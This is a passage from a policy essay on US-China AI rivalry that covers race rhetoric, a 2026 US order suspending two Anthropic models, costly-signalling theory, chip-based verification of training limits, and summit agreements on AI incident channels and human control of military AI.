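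A false warning of a race could also come true, because the fear it creates is real even if the original motive was profit. Rendall and colleagues think China may feel compelled to race if Americans keep insisting that a race is under way. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant at a 2025 meeting in Shanghai said the first line of the Action Plan had made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety measures.

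### The order against Anthropic

The US government can restrain American AI companies when it wants to. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the government ordered it to cut off access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by switching the models off for everyone, and it did so.

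Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, writes that the Commerce Department issued the order after officials reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details. It understood that the method was to ask Fable 5 to read some software and fix its flaws, which other public models could also do. Anthropic said that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but under a clear and fair law. Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, reported that the department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review.

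Earlier that month, Trump had signed an executive order setting up a voluntary system for reviewing advanced models. Just Security noted that the order explicitly disclaimed compulsory licensing, and predicted that courts would quickly stop attempts to impose it without a legal basis. The Commerce Department instead used its powers over exports. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted. *What Should Be Done* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) argued that the voluntary system had become compulsory in practice. The administration reportedly completed its rules in August but had not published them by October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) pointed out that outsiders still did not know which models the rules covered.

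The government's motive is unclear. Fear of foreign hackers would explain why it focused on foreign nationals, but not why it left other companies' models alone if, as Anthropic said, they had similar abilities. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the administration was punishing Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions. The limits on GPT-5.6 are some evidence against this, since OpenAI was not part of that dispute. Officials may have been worried about the models and also welcomed the chance to punish Anthropic.

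Whatever the motive, the administration slowed its own leading companies while telling the public that America had to win. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that such limits could help Chinese competitors, and the government imposed them anyway. It evidently considered some delays acceptable. That weakens the claim that competition with China rules out safety regulation, since a required test might delay a model by less than the 18 days Anthropic lost.

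Government control still has limits. The order covered the use of two finished models but did not forbid Anthropic from developing new ones. A government that acts only after a release also depends on the company to tell it what the model can do. The Chinese government has more control over what its companies release. The James Madison Institute notes that Beijing can veto the AI products its citizens use. Both governments could slow their companies down. Commercial rivalry sets much of the pace of AI development because the governments allow it to.

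The security dilemma therefore fits the two governments' policies on chips and weapons better than it fits the race to build better models. Companies would continue that race even if the governments trusted each other, although American politicians would then lose their main reason for leaving the companies alone. If one government offered a limit on AI that inspectors could check, the other's response would help show whether it also wants dominance for its own sake. A government motivated only by fear would have good reason to accept, even if it was ahead.

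## What could reduce the fear, and what has been tried

American and Chinese leaders have both said that people must stay in control of AI, but neither government seems much reassured. A government with hostile plans could say the same thing, so political scientists who study reassurance look for costly signals, which are acts that reveal intentions because such a government would be less willing to take them.

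### What makes a signal convincing

Suppose a state thinks its rival is equally likely to be security-seeking or greedy. Out of 100 such rivals, 50 would be of each kind. If 80 percent of the security-seeking rivals and 20 percent of the greedy ones would make a certain concession, then 50 rivals would make it, and 40 of those would be security-seeking. A state that sees the concession can therefore be 80 percent confident that its rival is security-seeking. If 80 percent of both kinds would make the concession, the state's confidence stays at 50 percent, however generous the concession looks.

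| Security-seeking states that would concede | Greedy states that would concede | Trust after a concession | Trust after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| 80% | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 1% | 91% | 48% |
| 95% | 60% | 61% | 11% |

The 10 percent row describes a concession so painful that few states of either kind would make it. A state that makes it gains a lot of trust, but one that refuses loses almost none. The last row describes an easy gesture, where a state gains little trust by agreeing and loses a great deal by refusing.

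A state that trusts its rival's motives may still doubt its restraint, because even a security-seeking rival may adopt a weapon out of fear. Suppose security-seeking rivals would restrain themselves four times in five and greedy ones never would. Then 80 percent trust that a rival is security-seeking means a 64 percent chance of restraint, just below the two-thirds needed for cooperation in the simplest stag hunt. A second concession as informative as the first would raise trust to 94 percent and the chance of restraint to about 75 percent.

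Andrew Kydd, in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), asked how large a concession should be. It has to be small enough for a security-seeking state to risk and large enough to deter a greedy one. If a security-seeking state gains 4 points from calming its rival and loses half a point for each unit of military strength it gives up, it would give up as many as 8 units. A greedy state gains 6 points, because a calm rival is easier to exploit, but loses a full point per unit, because it planned to use those forces. It would give up no more than 6 units, so only the security-seeking state would give up 7, and its rival could tell the two apart.

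If a calm rival were worth 9 units to the greedy state, it would give up as many as 9 to keep the rival calm, and no concession that a security-seeking state could safely make would prove that it wasn't greedy. This is a serious problem for AI, because a government that expected to gain a decisive lead within a year would value its rival's complacency very highly and might make large concessions to preserve it.

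Kydd's main example is the end of the Cold War. In 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. American officials dismissed this as propaganda, since the Soviet Union had just finished a series of tests and lost little by pausing. In December 1988 Gorbachev announced that he would cut the armed forces by 500,000 soldiers and withdraw thousands of tanks from Eastern Europe. Western leaders took these cuts much more seriously, because a government planning to attack Western Europe would have needed those tanks. But the Soviet economy was in trouble, so even a greedy leader might have wanted a cheaper army. Gorbachev's government also kept up the secret germ-weapons programme throughout, which shows that a signal in one area is weak evidence about another.

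Charles Glaser, in *Realists as Optimists* (1994), described three ways for a state to send such signals through its forces. It can agree to limit offensive weapons, choose defensive weapons when offensive ones would serve it better, or keep fewer forces than it thinks it needs. The first two depend on other states being able to tell defence from attack, which is difficult with AI. The remaining option, keeping fewer forces, is the most dangerous of the three if the rival turns out to be greedy.

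### What each country could signal about AI

| Possible signal | What it would reveal about motives | What it would cost | What it would expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing safety research | Little, since a greedy state also gains if its rival keeps control of its AI | Little, unless the research also makes models more capable | Some methods of training and testing |
| Reporting incidents | Something, if the report comes before the rival finds out | Embarrassment | Weaknesses that others could exploit |
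| Limiting military uses | More, the more useful the forbidden use is | Some military advantage | Little, unless inspectors check |
| Disclosing large computing projects | A good deal, since a state planning a surprise would hide them | The chance of a surprise | Targets for sabotage |
| Slowing development | The most, if the rival can confirm it | Sales, and perhaps a lead | The inner workings of AI laboratories |

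Sharing safety research may be worthwhile for safety, but it is unlikely to build much trust. American companies publish a good deal of safety work that Chinese officials can read, but the officials can learn nothing from it about what the Pentagon intends.

How convincing a signal is also depends on who sends it. A country that is behind has less to lose from a general slowdown, and may gain from one, so a Chinese call for limits is weaker evidence of good intentions than an American one would be. Each side can also explain away the other's gestures. Asia Times reported that when the United States proposed AI talks in the summer of 2026, Chinese state media and commentators said the Americans were acting out of fear that China was getting ahead.

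Slowing AI development would be the clearest signal of restraint, but only if the other country could verify it. Without outside inspection, a company can announce a pause and keep training a model.

### What inspectors could and could not see

Most proposals for verifying limits on AI start with chips, because training the largest models takes many of them and few factories can make the best ones. A data centre with 100,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips would need roughly 200 megawatts of power, enough for more than 150,000 American homes. Satellites can photograph its cooling equipment and the power lines leading to it, so foreign analysts can find most very large data centres and estimate their size.

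Outside observers cannot tell what the chips in a data center are doing. They could be training a new model, answering customers' questions or recommending videos. In a 2023 paper, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way for inspectors to check. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model held in their memory. Developers would keep records of each training run, and inspectors would check that the records accounted for the snapshots.

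Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a state secretly used 1 percent of its declared chips for a forbidden training run, an inspector who checked 300 at random would have about a 95 percent chance of picking at least one of them, whether the state had declared a hundred thousand chips or ten million. But inspectors cannot sample chips they do not know about, such as smuggled ones. Counting chips as they leave the factory would help with future production but not with chips already sold.

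Both countries would also have to trust the equipment that took the snapshots. Beijing already suspects Nvidia's chips of containing back doors, so it is unlikely to accept American monitoring devices without examining them closely. As Chinese companies switch to domestic chips, American inspectors would likewise have to decide whether to trust Chinese hardware.

Some progress in AI leaves little to inspect. Better training methods reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability. If that amount halved every eight months, a fixed limit on training runs would, after two years, allow a model that would have needed eight times the limit at the start. A developer can also improve a finished model with much less computing power than it took to train, or use many copies of it for research. An agreement that limited only the size of training runs would cover none of this. It would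 work best as a temporary way to slow the largest projects, and the two governments would have to keep lowering the limit.

### When inspection helps an attacker

Inspection can fail even when it is technically possible. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that the main obstacle to arms control is the tension between catching cheating and protecting military secrets. A visit that confirms how many weapons a country has may also show where they are and how well they are guarded.

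The table gives invented figures for an AI agreement.

| Type of inspection | Chance of catching a violation | Increase in the chance that sabotage would succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and electricity use | 20% | 1 point |
| Counting chips inside data centres | 50% | 5 points |
| Examining what the chips have run | 80% | 20 points |

Suppose each government wants at least a 70 percent chance of catching the other cheating, and neither will accept an increase of more than 10 points in its own exposure. No type of inspection meets both conditions, so the two governments could want the same limit, and know that they both want it, but still have no agreement they could sign.

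Iraq in the 1990s is one of Coe and Vaynman's cases. After the Gulf War, United Nations inspectors had the right to search the country for banned weapons. Iraq obstructed them even though it had destroyed most of its stocks, partly because it feared that inspections could reveal how the government protected Saddam Hussein. That fear was reasonable, since the United States and Britain bombed Iraq in December 1998, and American newspapers reported in 1999 that American intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi security forces.

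Careful design can reduce the problem. Under the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors lived outside the gates of a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. They checked large containers leaving the sites and did not need to tour the factories. An equivalent for AI would be a device that confirms a data centre has kept to a limit and reveals nothing else. In the table, this would keep the chance of detection at 80 percent and lower the exposure, perhaps to below 10 points. Researchers have proposed such devices, but any device would have to withstand tampering by a government with strong reasons to cheat.

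A state can also safely reveal more if an attacker could do less with the information. Mazarr's advice to spread out and protect data centres would therefore make inspection easier to accept. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends threatening to sabotage a rival's AI projects, which would make the rival less willing to accept inspection.

### From Geneva to Washington, 2024 to 2026

The two governments have not come close to negotiating inspections. Their official contacts on AI have produced general statements, a forum for talks and a promise to warn each other of accidents.

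Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to hold talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 but issued no joint statement. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their technology. No second round followed before Biden left office.

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the statement, which matters because their later accounts of AI agreements have not always matched. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022, so only China's agreement was new. The commitment reveals little about either government's intentions, because a greedy government is as unwilling as a peaceful one to let a machine start a nuclear war. Neither country can check whether the other is keeping the promise,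 and neither has said how it would check.

When Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi discussed AI regulation and agreed to start talks between their governments, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Trade was more prominent than AI. *China and the U.S. Agreed to 'Strategic Stability' in Beijing*, by Zongyuan Zoe Liu of the Council on Foreign Relations, compares the two official accounts. The White House emphasised purchases and called two new boards, for trade and investment, the "cornerstone" of the agreement. The Chinese account emphasised respect for China's "core interests", Taiwan above all. The trade board was meant for goods that neither side considers sensitive, which seemed to exclude AI and advanced chips.

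The promised AI talks began as part of a trade negotiation. On 20 September the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng met the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, in New York. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) contains one sentence about AI.

Four days later Xi met Trump at the White House. In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026), Xi said the two countries should develop their own strengths in AI instead of guarding against each other, work together to prevent its misuse, and keep it under human control. Trump agreed that AI concerned the future of humanity and that the two countries should keep talking. But he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Both leaders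 had rejected recent calls from within the American technology industry to slow down, ChinaTechNews' *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026) reported.

At the Washington summit, the United States and China promised to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November. They also promised to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents, and agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

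The two published texts, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side, are nearly identical except for the name of the technology. The American text uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI in general, and the White House said that both sides had agreed to use that term. The Chinese text uses "AI". The difference is mostly harmless, but it could make the scope of a channel for "super intelligence incidents" unclear. To most researchers, superintelligence means a system far beyond human ability, which does not yet exist, so the channel might cover any failure of an ordinary chatbot or nothing.

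Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which AI incidents would be serious enough to report or what a warning would have to contain. By mid-November the two governments had not said publicly who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

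### What the two leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. Before the meeting, Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) noted that the dialogue included no commitment to slow AI development.

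Accounts of what they agreed differ. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent told CNBC the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and he called this one of the trip's main achievements. The official Chinese report, Yang and Wang's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), does not mention military decisions. In it, Xi says the two countries should work together to guard against AI's risks and keep it under human control, much as he had said in Washington. Trump went further than both accounts, telling reporters that he and Xi had agreed to draw up AI safety rules together, according to Sputnik's *特朗普表示与习近平主席就制定人工智能领域的共同安全措施达成一致* (2026).

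These statements may all be true, since official summaries leave things out. China may also have agreed privately to something it did not want to announce. But China could easily disown a promise that only the other side has published.

Bessent's wording also varied. He said that people should be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI, and then that "no major military operation" should begin without a person. The first, broader version would require someone to approve each target, while the second would let an officer launch a swarm of drones that chose their own targets. An American official could therefore say that the Pentagon's planned autonomous weapons comply with the agreement, while a Chinese official could say that they violate it. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported nine days after the meeting that neither side had explained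 how the understanding would work.

It is unclear how much of the September agreement the governments have carried out. The Chinese report on Shenzhen mentions neither a session of the AI dialogue nor a working incident channel. It does say the two sides will write an action plan for the whole relationship. The leaders expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December, which would be a natural time to settle the details.

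The United States sent mixed signals. Three days before the meeting, it tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips. When Bessent announced the military understanding in an interview, he also said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. An official in Beijing would probably give more weight to the chip restrictions because, unlike the understanding, they cost American companies money.

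Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Even if he is right, their friendship will not bind their successors.

### Cooperation without trust or a slowdown

The case for the talks is that some kinds of cooperation help even rivals who distrust each other and intend to keep racing. Neither country gains if the other loses control of an AI system or mistakes an accident for an attack. Bessent takes this view, saying the understanding about human involvement had nothing to do with competition.

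The hotline between Washington and Moscow worked in this way. The two governments set it up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, but kept building missiles. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship during the 1967 war, the United States used the hotline to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying to help the ship. Without the message, Soviet commanders might have thought the Americans were joining the war.

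An AI incident channel could prevent a similar mistake. Suppose an American AI agent breaks into a Chinese power company's network, and Chinese officials think there is a 30 percent chance that it was an accident. If the United States would send a warning after 80 percent of accidents but only 20 percent of deliberate attacks, a warning raises their estimate to 63 percent. If it would send warnings just as often to disguise deliberate attacks, the estimate stays at 30 percent. The channel therefore requires little trust, but the country sending the warning needs a reputation for using it honestly, which it could earn by using the channel regularly for minor incidents. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (2026), by Steve Kelly, Sylvia Mishra and Catherine Murphy of the Institute for Security and Technology, calls for regular contact.

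Governments may be slow to report incidents they could hide. After the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly for two days, until Swedish instruments had detected the radiation. Within five months, governments had adopted a convention requiring early notice of such accidents. Radiation crosses borders, so a government that stays silent is likely to be found out. An AI system that misbehaves inside a laboratory leaves no trace abroad, so a similar agreement on AI would depend much more on the United States and China being honest with each other.

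### Why talks may change little

Critics can reply that dialogue does not change what either side gains by racing or loses by falling behind. In the games described earlier, talking alters the outcome only if it changes those payoffs or persuades one government that the other will restrain itself. Neither government has promised restraint in developing AI, so neither has a promise from the other to believe. Liu's judgement of the Beijing summit also fits the later meetings. Liu thought regular contact could reduce miscalculation, but that the new boards were "a management device" and left the main sources of rivalry untouched.

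Other channels between the two countries also have a discouraging record, because China has tended to close them when relations are worst. It suspended several military contacts in August 2022 after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. In February 2023 it refused a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. In July 2024 it suspended talks on nuclear arms control over American weapons sales to Taiwan. Chinese officials regard such contacts partly as a reward for good behaviour, while American officials see them as a safety measure for when relations are bad. If China cut off a channel during a crisis over Taiwan, the two countries would lose it when an AI accident was most likely to look like an attack.

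Talks could even do harm if leaders used them as a substitute for limits on AI. A president could point to the talks when voters worry about AI, and would then have less need to restrict any company.

These objections are strong when the fear is of a decisive lead, because exchanging testing methods will not reassure a government that thinks its rival may soon be able to dominate it. They are weaker on accidents, where an honest warning can help at once. The talks could also help prepare for limits. Inspectors would need agreed definitions of a dangerous model and a serious incident, as well as tests that both countries accept, and the governments could work these out in the talks while giving up little. A reasonable test of the talks' value over the next year is whether the governments publish a shared list of reportable incidents and whether either reports an incident that the other had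 not already discovered.

The theory of reassurance applies to AI, but governments have fewer good signals than they did with conventional forces. NATO could watch Soviet tanks leave Eastern Europe, but neither Washington nor Beijing can yet confirm that the other has stopped training a model. The gestures made so far required so little sacrifice that a greedy government would have made them too. Gestures that would reveal more about a government's intentions, such as opening large computing projects to inspection, would also show a hostile rival where to strike.
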